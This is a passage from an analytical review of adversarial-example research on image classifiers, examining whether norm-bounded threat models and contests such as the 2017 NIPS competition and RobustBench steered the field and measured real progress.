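Within a month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) contradicted the 7.1% figure in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, which attacked a model that Kannan and colleagues had released. The original tests had used at most ten attack steps. With up to 1,000 steps and the same ε, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced its target label 98.6% of the time. An undefended network also scored roughly zero. With Δr at about zero, p* is about 1, so no realistic share of attacks would justify the model's loss of clean accuracy.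 Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published numbers came from other models, which they had not released.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran a broader test, which included the combination of logit pairing and adversarial training that Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended. They trained models on Tiny ImageNet and attacked them with ε at 16/255:

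| Model | Clean pictures | 10 attack steps, 1 start | 400 attack steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Trained on half clean, half attacked pictures | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| The same with logit pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

Logit pairing did help, but by about 4 points under the stronger attack, compared with the 24 that Kannan and colleagues had reported on ImageNet. With pairing, the model's break-even rate is 26% under the weaker attack and 37% under the stronger one. Testing a defense against a weak attack therefore understates how often attacks must occur for the defense to be worthwhile, as Goodfellow himself had warned. These figures come from a different data set, so they can't be used to correct the 7.1%.

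### Whether close pictures look alike

Many defense papers treated a small Lp distance as a stand-in for a change that people would not notice. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018), Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued that closeness in Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike, because images can look alike without being close and can be close without looking alike.

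Other researchers had already disproved the claim that two images must be close in norm to look alike. They slightly shifted and rotated CIFAR-10 pictures of a dog and a horse. The results still looked much the same to a person but were at least 15.83 from the originals in L2 distance.

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 pictures, choosing from ten labels. One group saw unaltered pictures. Another saw pictures that an attack had altered to fool a network while leaving the content clear to people. A third saw pictures with changes of about the same Lp size that were meant to mislead people as well. For the digits, a team member made these changes by hand in a photo editor, with live feedback from the network. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm reduced the structural similarity between the original and the altered picture while keeping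 the Lp distance within the limit. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

| Norm and data | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | Under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Digits are the clearest case. Changing one pixel in twenty can turn one digit into another, and participants were confident in answers that differed from the original label. A classifier that kept the original label for the changed image would be wrong, but it would count as robust under a norm-bounded rule.

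The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence about the contests, because the changes were much larger than the contests allowed. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual limit of 8/255, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the RobustBench limit of 0.5. The largest limit in the 2017 competition was 16/255, or about 0.063. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower limits. Their study therefore shows that images within a large enough Lp limit may not look alike, but not that the contests' pictures had changed class.

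Goodfellow replies that the norm ball was meant only to supply labels for nearby pictures, not to model perception. For this purpose, it does no harm to exclude a shifted picture of a dog, which the test simply doesn't cover. Including pictures of a different class would do harm, but a small enough ε prevents that. This answers the complaint about perception well, at least for the values of ε that the contests used. It does not justify presenting imperceptibility as a security risk, as some papers did, and Goodfellow agrees with the critics about realism. One of his slides is titled "Real Attacks Will not be in the Norm Ball", and he calls norm-bounded games tools for basic research.

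### From the papers' rules to the contests

Gilmer and colleagues criticize the rules that the papers share but do not blame contests for them. The only contest they cite is the MNIST challenge, as evidence that the defense of Mądry and colleagues had survived many attempts to break it. They come closest to naming a cause when they remark that the number of papers using the Lp metric shows how quantifiable rules make follow-up research easier. Any paper with a formula and a public data set supplies such rules, just as a contest does.

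Readers who took up the critique did not blame contests either. Modern Descartes' blog post *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018) compares the field to someone searching for a key under a streetlight, who proves thoroughly that it isn't there when it lies just outside the lit area. The blog post *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?* suggests that small perturbations became popular because one short equation defines them, studying them takes no knowledge of any particular application, and the results are fun.

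Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow write that they assume a norm-bounded attacker because this simplified task is "more amenable to benchmark evaluations", and that realistic attackers would probably do something else. Kurakin and Goodfellow had worked on the 2017 competition. Their explanation shows that ease of scoring influenced what they studied, but it applies to any benchmark, including one that a research team runs privately.

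One later paper, *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues, 2021), criticizes a leaderboard directly. It argues that RobustBench's standard attack, AutoAttack, changes CIFAR-10 pictures so much that a simple detector can find them. The detector looks for traces of the attack in the frequencies of the picture or of the network's internal signals. In one test, only 0.33% of AutoAttack's pictures both fooled the network and escaped detection, compared with 47% for DeepFool, an older attack that searches for the smallest change that works. The paper concludes that such a strong benchmark "might hamper" the development of methods that would be useful in practice.

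The experiments by Lorenz and colleagues measure how easy the attacks are to detect, not what researchers chose to work on, so their warning about hampered development is speculation. The comparison also favors the defender, because the detector learned from examples of each attack while the attacks were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner had already broken many detectors by tailoring attacks to them. Lorenz and colleagues also object that the attack is too strong, which is a different complaint from Gilmer and colleagues' objection that the attacker has too few options.

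Goodfellow's role makes it hard to divide the dispute into two camps. He helped run the 2017 competition, which Kurakin led, and is the second author of Kurakin and colleagues' report on it. Less than a year after the final, he co-authored the critique. He saw no contradiction, because he valued the norm-bounded game as basic research and denied only that it modeled real security problems.

Blaming the contests also assumes that researchers would have studied more realistic attacks under different contest rules. Neither Gilmer and colleagues nor Lorenz and colleagues offer evidence for this.

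## The case that a simple, exact game was needed

Defenders of the norm ball reply that nobody knew how to score a more realistic game. They give four arguments for the ball: the correct label is known for inputs inside it, a model that fails inside it will also fail against attackers with fewer restrictions, exact rules make claims refutable, and a common task lets separate research groups compare their work. The last two arguments support any game with exact rules, so a critic can accept both and still want a different one.

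### Labels for pictures that nobody has labeled

Goodfellow notes in his 2018 lecture that asking people to label every picture an attacker submits is slow and expensive. Norm-bounded games avoid this through label propagation, in which every picture within a set distance of the original gets the same label. He calls the norm-bounded game a "toy game" and the "drosophila" of the field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is easy to breed. He values it because it is clear and because defenders had found even this simple game extremely difficult to win.

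Some limit on the attacker is unavoidable, because an attacker could otherwise "win" by changing the correct answer. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of someone who paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign. The result is a yield sign, so a classifier that labels it as one is right.

Goodfellow prefers L∞ for images because it stops an attacker from concentrating the whole perturbation in a few pixels, which could erase a stroke of a digit or draw a new one. His MNIST measurements also imply an upper limit on ε. The closest two images of different digits, a 4 and a 9, are 0.76 apart in L∞, so an image halfway between them is 0.38 from each. That image lies outside both images' ε-balls when ε is 0.3, as in the MNIST challenge, but inside both when ε is 0.4, where label propagation would label it both a 4 and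 a 9.

For some MNIST digits, a perturbation limit of ε = 0.3 is large enough to change which digit people see. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to make such changes to 100 random test digits, both by algorithm and by hand. The algorithm looked for the closest digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide. An attempt succeeded if more than 70% of the human labelers agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.3, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of the digits and the hand edits on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

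They then tested the pictures on a network with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could move it away from the correct original label. On the handmade pictures, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time, about as often as chance. Although the proof was valid, it relied on the original labels, which were wrong for these pictures.

Color pictures at the usual ε of 8/255 are a milder case. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled each one. The team called a picture valid if two of the four gave the original label or one person gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid.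 Leaving them out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The study was small, and its three participants also misread some of the unaltered pictures. The attacks targeted an unusually robust network, and earlier work had found that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. Label propagation therefore seems to have worked for most pictures at the CIFAR-10 limit, but it may become less reliable as networks improve.

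A better distance measure could help, but a perfect one is out of reach because building it would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues define a perfect measure as one that always puts two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. With such a measure, one labeled example per class would be enough to classify every other picture by its nearest example. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that if a second neural network serves as the judge, the attacker can fool it and the classifier together.

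This is the strongest of the four arguments, because a critic who demands a perfect automatic test is asking for a solution to the problem the game was meant to study. The argument does not rule out other imperfect tests, or paying people to check the labels.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones. They still consider the game useful, because a model that fails against small perturbations will "almost certainly" fail in more realistic settings too. The argument rests on one set of options containing another. Let S be the pictures that the attacker may submit under the norm-bounded rules and T the pictures that a real attacker could submit. If T contains all of S, the real attacker can use every attack that works in the game, so

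robust accuracy over T ≤ robust accuracy over S.

A network that classifies 45.8% of images correctly against an attacker limited to the norm ball cannot do better against an equally well-informed attacker who can also crop, rotate and repaint the images.

The inequality no longer holds if T leaves out part of S. Mangal and colleagues, who defend the norm ball, concede that its attacker is too weak, because real attackers need not stay close to the original, and too strong, because setting every pixel requires complete control over the classifier's input. The boxing pirate, who uploads a video file, has that control, but someone who puts stickers on a stop sign does not, because the camera, the light and the viewing angle also affect the pixels. A model could therefore fail inside the ball and still withstand the stickers.

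Even where the inequality holds, accuracy inside the ball only sets an upper limit on accuracy against a freer attacker. Suppose one model scores 75% inside the ball and another 50%. Against the freer attacker, the first might score 10% and the second 40%. The necessity argument therefore justifies rejecting a model that does badly in the game, but not expecting the top model on a leaderboard to be the safest. The MNIST challenge network kept 88% accuracy against the best attack on its leaderboard, but its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues changed the background.

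Nor does the score cover the test set attack. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calculates the damage when the attacker keeps resubmitting the first picture that works. If a classifier gets 2% of ordinary pictures wrong, the search takes 50 tries on average. Over 10,000 inputs, the error rate is then

(10,000 − 50) / 10,000 = 99.5%.

To keep this figure down to 5%, the classifier could misclassify only about one ordinary picture in 10,000. How much this matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt for the attacker. An intruder who tries different glasses at a guarded door risks arrest each time, so the average over random starting points is informative in that case. But someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts can keep trying until one gets past the detector.

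### Claims that one attack can refute

Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense needs a threat model even if its inventors have no interest in security, because experiments must be able to refute a scientific claim. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of such a claim: 90% accuracy under L∞ changes of up to 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. An attack that lowers accuracy below 90% under those conditions refutes the claim. Checking the attack takes only subtraction and counting, so neither side has to judge whether a picture looks suspicious or an attacker is plausible.

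The same rule restrains attackers. If researchers claim that a defense resists L2 changes of up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues would not call a successful L∞ attack that exceeds this limit a break, though it may be worth publishing. In the adversarial logit pairing dispute, Engstrom and colleagues kept to the original ε, so Kannan and colleagues had no grounds to call the attack unfair. A claim to resist "realistic" attacks would have left much more room for argument.

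Searching for the worst case can also reveal failures that ordinary testing misses. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, but an adversary searching for it may find it.

But exact claims can be very hard to check. Failed attacks cannot confirm a claim of robustness, however many there are, because a single new attack can still refute it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore expected more of the "cycles of falsification" in which 18 defenses had already failed. They preferred to test models on whole families of content-preserving changes that the designers had not used in training. The rules of such a test can be just as exact, and measuring the error rate requires no search for the worst case.

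*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) shows that falsifiability does not require a norm ball. It defines a threat model as any function that measures the threat from a change, together with a threshold, and treats the Lp norms as "a natural starting point". Researchers who study rotated pictures, for example, can limit the angle instead of the pixel values.

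A mathematical guarantee would end the cycle of attack and defense for attacks inside the ball. A certifier is a program that approves a prediction only after proving that no change within ε would alter it. The share of test pictures that are both correctly labeled and approved is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and no future attack within ε can push accuracy below it. Mangal and colleagues see such guarantees as the way out of the "cat-and-mouse game" between attackers and defenders. The proof requires a formula for the allowed changes. If the network was not designed for certification, the best methods of the time could take five minutes per picture on a small network and still leave at least a fifth of the cases undecided. The guarantee also depends on the labels carried over from the original pictures, as the certified MNIST network showed.

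### A common task for strangers

The fourth argument comes from machine learning in general. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces it to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted what researchers now call the Common Task Framework. Concrete problems with measurable results replaced grand claims about artificial intelligence. Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) lists the framework's ingredients as a public data set, a fixed measure of performance, competitors and a public leaderboard.

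Donoho, a statistician, credits this practice, combined with shared data and code, with much of the field's rapid progress. Competitors could adjust a method, submit it, see the score and try again. He argues that all three parts matter. Some DARPA contests let entrants keep their methods secret, so the others learned who had won but not necessarily how. Donoho draws on four decades of watching such contests and offers no controlled comparison, so his evidence that the practice caused the progress is suggestive at best.

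The more modest claim is that common tests protect against researchers choosing tests that favor their own methods. *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) attributes weak baselines, reporting bias and inconsistent evaluations in scientific machine learning to the lack of a common standard. Kurakin and colleagues organized the 2017 competition for a similar reason.

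Researchers in adversarial machine learning also tried a looser arrangement. A website called RobustML collected the claims made for defenses and outsiders' attempts to refute them, but ran no standard attack. According to Croce and colleagues, too few outsiders sent in evaluations for it to give a full picture of the field. A common task also needs a good scoring rule. Another benchmark, DEEPSEC, ran many attacks against many defenses, but it reported average results instead of the worst case and allowed excessively large perturbations.

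Supporters of the method acknowledge its drawbacks. Donoho finds the approach radical in its clarity and simplicity, "but also in its narrowness of focus". *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) recommends it because impartial third parties prepare the data and keep part of it secret, but warns that communities that adopt it can develop a "singular focus" on optimizing the score. Tests also become less reliable with heavy use. Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become too closely fitted to the few public networks everyone tried them on. These drawbacks support part of the critics' case, because a common task works by getting many people to concentrate on the same narrow problem.

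### Sound as science, oversold as security

A middle view is that the bounded problem is good basic research and becomes a mistake only when researchers present it as security. Gilmer and colleagues suggest this themselves when they ask authors either to adopt a realistic threat model or to give another reason for studying small perturbations. They find it appealing to present defenses against such perturbations as contributions to machine learning. In a footnote under his own name, Goodfellow adds that this work may later help with security if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar distinction to language models and want researchers to state in every paper which purpose it serves.

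One scientific purpose is to compare machines with people. Carlini and colleagues point out that networks can match or beat people on ordinary pictures but do no better than guessing after changes that would hardly affect a person's performance. This gap is worth explaining whether or not anyone would profit from the attack.

Robustness inside a norm ball is easily confused with robustness in general. According to *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), researchers first chose norm-bounded attacks on MNIST as a toy task because the data set was so simple. Several years later, papers were arguing that a classifier whose answer stayed constant inside the ball was robust to adversarial examples in general.

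Each side would count a different result as failure. Goodfellow stated the result that disappointed him, and the other entries follow from each side's claims.

| Position | Who holds it | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The ball supplies labels | Goodfellow | People often disagree with the carried label |
| Small-change robustness is necessary | Carlini and colleagues; Croce and colleagues; Mangal and colleagues | Models that fail inside the ball regularly withstand real attackers |
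| Exact claims are refutable | Carlini and colleagues | Nobody can settle whether an attack has broken a defense |
| A common task speeds up progress | Donoho, for data science in general | Scores rise through tricks that are useless elsewhere |
| The game is basic research | Goodfellow; Gilmer and colleagues as an option | Solutions work only inside the ball and explain nothing beyond it |
| Security work needs a real attacker | Gilmer and colleagues | Someone finds a real attacker who has to stay inside the ball |

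Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method, perhaps a Bayesian network (one that estimates its own uncertainty), would do well both inside the norm ball and on images outside it, which were hard to label. By June 2018 the best results came from training directly on the game's scoring measure, and the defenses did not work outside the ball. He called this disappointing but did not want to abandon the game. He recommended looking for defenses that do not train on the score, adding attack models other than norm balls, and studying "messy real problems in addition to clean toy problems".

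## Did the contests narrow the field or follow it?

If the contests steered research, researchers would have studied something else without them. Norm-bounded work should have become more common after the first contests opened in mid-2017, later papers should have copied the contests' settings, and work on other threats should have taken up a smaller share of research. But researchers could also have adopted the norm ball from the papers of 2013 and 2014, chosen it because bounded experiments are easy to run, or kept using it because reviewers wanted comparable numbers. Any of these would also produce many norm-bounded papers after 2017, so the number of papers alone can't show whether the contests steered research. Publication dates are more useful, since a contest cannot have influenced a paper that came out before it.

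### The convention before 2017

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Researchers publish the first attacks on spam filters that learn from data |
| December 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change that fools an image classifier |
| December 2014 | The fast gradient sign method appears, with a limit of ε on every pixel value |
| June 2016 | A paper on malware detection limits how many features the attacker may change |
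| May 2017 | Google Brain announces the NIPS competition |
| June 2017 | Mądry and colleagues publish their defense and invite attacks on it |
| July to October 2017 | The NIPS competition runs |
| December 2017 | Researchers post attacks that rotate a picture or add a conspicuous patch |
| July 2018 | Gilmer and colleagues publish their critique |
| 2018 | The Adversarial Vision Challenge runs without a cap on distance |
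| 2020 | RobustBench opens |

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, say the field changed direction after the 2013 paper. Before it, researchers had generally attacked systems that provide security, such as spam filters and virus detectors. Afterwards they asked whether any application of machine learning was secure, and looked for the smallest change that would fool it. Serban and colleagues complain that papers on neural networks seemed unaware of the older research and overlooked threat modeling. Gilmer and colleagues make much the same complaint. The habit they criticize began more than three years before the contests.

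Mądry and colleagues, who organized the first challenges, did not see their game as new either. They wrote that most earlier work fit naturally into their formula for adversarial training. Norm limits had reached even malware research by June 2016, before any contest had promoted them.

### Dating the defense papers

Gilmer and colleagues cite 70 references for the defense literature that they criticize. Three are duplicates, which leaves 67 papers. Their dates in the reference list allow a direct test:

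| Date | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2014 and 2015 | 2 |
| 2016 | 8 |
| January to May 2017 | 15 |
| Later conferences, but probably in circulation by May 2017 | 3 |
| June 2017 (Mądry and colleagues) | 1 |
| July 2017 or later | 38 |

At least 25 of the 67 papers (37%) came out before any contest opened, and the true figure is probably 28 (42%). The NIPS organizers announced their competition in May 2017, and six of the 25 papers date from that month. Those six are very unlikely to be responses to the announcement, because planning, running and writing up a study takes more than a few weeks. Even without them, 19 papers predate the announcement.

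The pace of publication is more informative, and the contests did not visibly speed it up. The list gains 15 to 18 papers in the five months before the contests, or 3 to 3.6 a month, and 39 in the roughly 13 months from June 2017 to the critique, or 3 a month. The surge in this literature came in early 2017, before the contests began.

The contests could have influenced up to 38 papers, but only if those papers would otherwise have used different rules. At least one of the 38 is directly linked to a contest, since the team that came second among the NIPS defenses wrote it about the method they had entered.

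This test has limits. Gilmer and colleagues chose the papers to illustrate a shared set of rules, so the list is not a complete survey, and a few entries, such as one on road-sign stickers and one on making attacks transfer better, fit the rules loosely. The list also leaves out most papers with other threat models, so it cannot show whether norm-bounded work displaced them. It ends in mid-2018, two years before RobustBench. Still, the dates rule out the simplest version of the charge, that the contests created the norm-bounded literature.

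### The momentum attack and its descendants

Copying is easier to find. The NIPS competition most clearly influenced research on transfer attacks, the only kind its rules allowed. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that won both attack tracks. The method addresses a dilemma: a single large gradient step often fails even on the network that supplied the gradient, while many small steps almost always fool that network but fit the picture so closely to it that they are less likely to fool others.

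The momentum attack keeps a running total g of the gradients so far, and moves each pixel value according to the sign of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(gₜ₊₁)

T is the number of steps, and μ sets how much of the running total g carries over from one step to the next. Dividing each step's gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, puts all the gradients on the same scale. Each pixel value moves by ε/T per step, so after T steps it has moved by at most ε and the image is still inside the norm ball. With μ = 0, this is the ordinary multi-step attack. The winning non-targeted entry used T = 10 and μ = 1, which makes g a plain sum of the scaled gradients.

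Suppose the scaled gradient at one pixel value is 3 in the first step, 2 in the second and −1 in the third. The ordinary attack reverses direction in the third step. The momentum attack adds the three values to get 4, so it continues in the same direction. A direction that helps in most steps is less likely to be specific to one network at one point, which may be why the results transfer better.

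Dong and colleagues computed attacks on one network, Inception v3, and tried them on others. The table shows how often each attack caused an error.

| Attack | Inception v3 itself | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | A network with ensemble adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 4.8% |
| Many steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% | 4.1% |
| Many steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% | 7.8% |

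Adding momentum to the multi-step attack roughly doubled its success rate on other networks, though the defended network still resisted more than 90% of attacks. Attacking several networks at once raised the success rate further. Many others used the attacks as a benchmark, as Dong and colleagues had hoped.

Many variants followed. One computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated direction is about to take the picture. Another samples neighboring pictures to make the gradient less erratic, and a third averages the gradients of several points along a line. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review that sorts transfer attacks into six categories, covers several of these variants. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds a refinement to eight momentum-based attacks and reports that it generally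 raises their success rates. Researchers also use momentum-based attacks in other fields. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tests seven attacks on medical imaging models, and at least three of them use momentum.

Some of these papers use the competition's materials as well as its winning idea. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) uses the 1,000 development images from 2017, which it describes as common in earlier studies. Its usual settings are ε = 16/255, the largest limit in the competition, and the winning entry's ten steps and decay factor of 1.0. It also tests its attack against the defenses that placed first, second and third in 2017, so the competition's winners were still among its benchmarks eight years later.

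This is good evidence that a contest can set the habits of a specialty. It is weaker evidence about the whole field, because these papers are known descendants, not a random sample. Serban and colleagues catalogued 28 attacks in 2020 and rated the research impact of each with up to three stars. They gave the momentum attack two stars, and gave three to both the fast gradient sign method and the attack of Mądry and colleagues. The competition gave later researchers a strong baseline, a perturbation limit and a free set of images, but it did not invent transfer attacks, which Szegedy and colleagues had already demonstrated in 2013.

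### How 8/255 became standard

The standard limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, appeared both in the paper by Mądry and colleagues and in their challenge. Because the two came out together, nobody can separate their influence. The limit caught on quickly. By early 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had used it, rounded to 0.031, in its example of a precise claim. RobustBench later adopted it as a standard.

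Bunzel counted 186 models on RobustBench in July 2026:

| Data set | Limit | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 20 |

Of the 186 models, 136 (73%) are ranked at 8/255. But RobustBench has no L∞ ranking for CIFAR-10 at any other limit, so the count is better evidence that people used the leaderboard than that they preferred this limit. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the count date from 2024, which suggests that the leaderboard attracts fewer entries than it once did.

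RobustBench may have narrowed the choice of defenses more than the choice of threats. Of the 45 defenses in the catalog by Serban and colleagues, nine are forms of adversarial training. The others include detectors, programs that clean up a picture before it is classified, changes to the network's design, and methods with a proof of robustness. Bunzel describes all 186 models he counted as adversarially trained. The leaderboard's entry conditions exclude some alternatives, such as defenses with a random step. Others disappeared because attackers broke them, and a leaderboard is useful if it helps researchers drop failed methods sooner.

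There is no good evidence for the stronger charge that researchers now need a RobustBench result to publish. RobustBench itself requires a paper, accepting a model only if a public one describes it. Bunzel calls AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard test, widely accepted, and reviewers may well ask for it. But asking for a test is different from asking for a place in a ranking, and no figures show how often reviewers do either.

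### Did work on other threats decline?

If the contests had drawn researchers away from other attacks, the effect should have been strongest while they were running or just afterwards. Yet work on road signs with stickers appeared in July 2017, the month the NIPS competition opened, and attacks with rotated pictures and conspicuous patches appeared that December, two months after it closed. These attacks remained a minority. Of the 28 attacks in the 2020 catalog, five change a picture's geometry, for example by rotating it, and the other 23 add some form of noise.

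Counts for later years are large but mix different kinds of work. Waseda University's *New pages* describes a well-known list of papers on adversarial examples that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept until September 2025, when it had 13,697 entries. A research group at the university has continued the list using a classifier trained on the original, and by September 1, 2026, the group had added 2,806 papers. Among the papers from August 2026, the ten that the classifier rated most likely to belong on the list include work on malware detectors, network intrusion, traffic signs and aerial photographs. The lower-ranked papers include many on language models and poisoned training data.

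The field as a whole therefore extends well beyond norm balls. But the figures don't show what share of the papers uses them, or how that share changed after 2017. Work on other threats could have grown in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of the field. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, reports that attacks on pixel values within set constraints still get more attention than any other kind.

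Research on spam and malware is older than the image contests and works under a different constraint, since its attackers have to deliver an advertisement or a working program. Between 2016 and 2018, while image researchers were settling on norm balls, other researchers published at least four papers on evading malware detectors, including one on fooling detectors that read a program's entire file.

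Malware research had no norm-bounded contest and stayed realistic, but its subject could explain the realism. A program may stop working if someone changes a few of its bytes at random, so researchers have to check that it still runs. A photograph remains recognizable after any small change, so limiting the size of the change seems natural. Malware researchers also had real attackers to study. Where they did adopt a norm limit, as in the paper of June 2016, they did so without a contest, which fits the view that the convention spread mainly through papers.

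### Cheap experiments and publishing incentives

Serban and colleagues suggest why noise attacks are so common. Most of these attacks use the gradient or a similar measure of how the output responds to each pixel. This is usually faster than fully searching for the smallest change, so researchers can run the attacks inside the training loop. The attacks also use the same tools as ordinary training, so anyone who can train a network can attack one with little extra work. Testing a disguise or an altered road sign, by contrast, requires cameras, props and people.

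Journals and conferences add their own incentives. Carlini described them in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (February 2020), after he and three colleagues had broken 13 published defenses. Two of those colleagues, Brendel and Mądry, had organized contests. According to Carlini, the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences had each received between 50 and 100 papers on defenses, too many for the available experts to review. He said some flawed papers got through because no qualified reviewer saw them.

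Authors also had little reason to test their own defenses rigorously. Someone who spends six months building a defense and then breaks it has a negative result that no conference will accept. Carlini, who did not accuse anyone of cheating, thought that good attacks take time and that people with little time will not spend it on work that nobody requires and that can only hurt them.

His most relevant complaint was that, as far as he could tell, the only way to get a defense accepted was to claim that it worked under all threat models, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers that assumed more restricted attackers and that conferences kept rejecting. In computer security, it is normal to design a defense for an attacker with limited abilities, such as one who cannot see the model. A researcher who followed the advice of Gilmer and colleagues and defended one real system against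 one plausible attacker would have had trouble publishing the result.

In Carlini's account, reviewers asked for sweeping claims, which complicates the idea that they pushed researchers toward norm-bounded threat models by asking for comparable numbers. A white-box attack inside a norm ball suits the demand for sweeping claims because it looks like the hardest possible test but is easy to run. His account is one expert's impression, without a count of rejected papers, but he had reviewed and broken enough defenses to know the field well. The pressures he describes would have existed without any contest.

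Machine learning research also tends to concentrate on a few benchmarks. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which data sets papers used from 2015 to 2020. It found that researchers working on the same task relied on fewer and fewer data sets, and that a small number of elite institutions had introduced many of the most popular ones. The study covers data sets, not threat models, so it doesn't directly test the charge against the contests. But its findings make some narrowing likely even without the contests. MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were already standard when the contests adopted them.

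### The contests' share

The contests can be held responsible for the specific settings researchers used much more than for the norm-bounded threat model itself. That model predated the contests, and the number of papers using it was already growing quickly. The contests added a perturbation limit of 16/255 and a set of 1,000 images for transfer attacks, and they made 8/255 a fixed limit in the ranking of defenses.

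The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge departed from convention by dropping the cap on distance and letting attackers query the models. Its rules did not displace the fixed ε, and two years later RobustBench went back to fixed limits and white-box attacks. One case proves little, but it suggests that contests can't easily redirect research and have most influence when they reward what researchers are already doing.

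The contests probably did help the norm-bounded convention last. By 2018, anyone who stayed with it had free images, trained networks and published scores to compare with, while anyone who wanted to study a different attacker had to build most of this from scratch. That disadvantage grew with every paper that reused the old materials. Measuring its effect would take a yearly count of papers by threat model, starting well before 2017. Until someone makes one, the evidence supports only the claim that the contests standardized a narrow problem others had already chosen and made it easier to keep working on.

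## Did the leaderboards measure real progress?

Defenders of the norm ball promised that exact rules would separate the defenses that work from those that only seem to. To test this, researchers can attack a published model harder within the same limit and measure how much its score drops. The test doesn't depend on whether the norm ball matters. Many defenses from before 2020 lost most of their score, while the leading scores on RobustBench have dropped much less.

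### The broken defenses

Researchers rarely publish an attack on a single defense. They look for a weakness that many defenses share and break several at once, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Carlini and Wagner broke ten defenses in 2017, all designed to detect adversarial images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018, Tramèr and three colleagues broke 13 in 2020, and a team led by Croce broke nine in 2022. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) says he has broken over 30 published defenses and about a dozen unpublished ones.

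These counts do not give a failure rate, because attackers choose their targets and nobody has tested every defense. Most would be hard to test because outsiders cannot easily run them. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched ten years of preprints, they found 1,652 papers that might propose a defense and picked out 211 distinct defenses with public code. After a few hours' work on each, they could run only 46. They do not suggest that the other papers are wrong.

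### How a defense hides its errors

Gradient masking is the most common reason for a false claim of robustness. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to one decimal place before it classifies the picture. Values of 0.42 and 0.43 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attacker with an ε of 0.1 can still raise 0.42 to 0.52, which rounds to 0.5. The harmful change still gets through, but the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find it.

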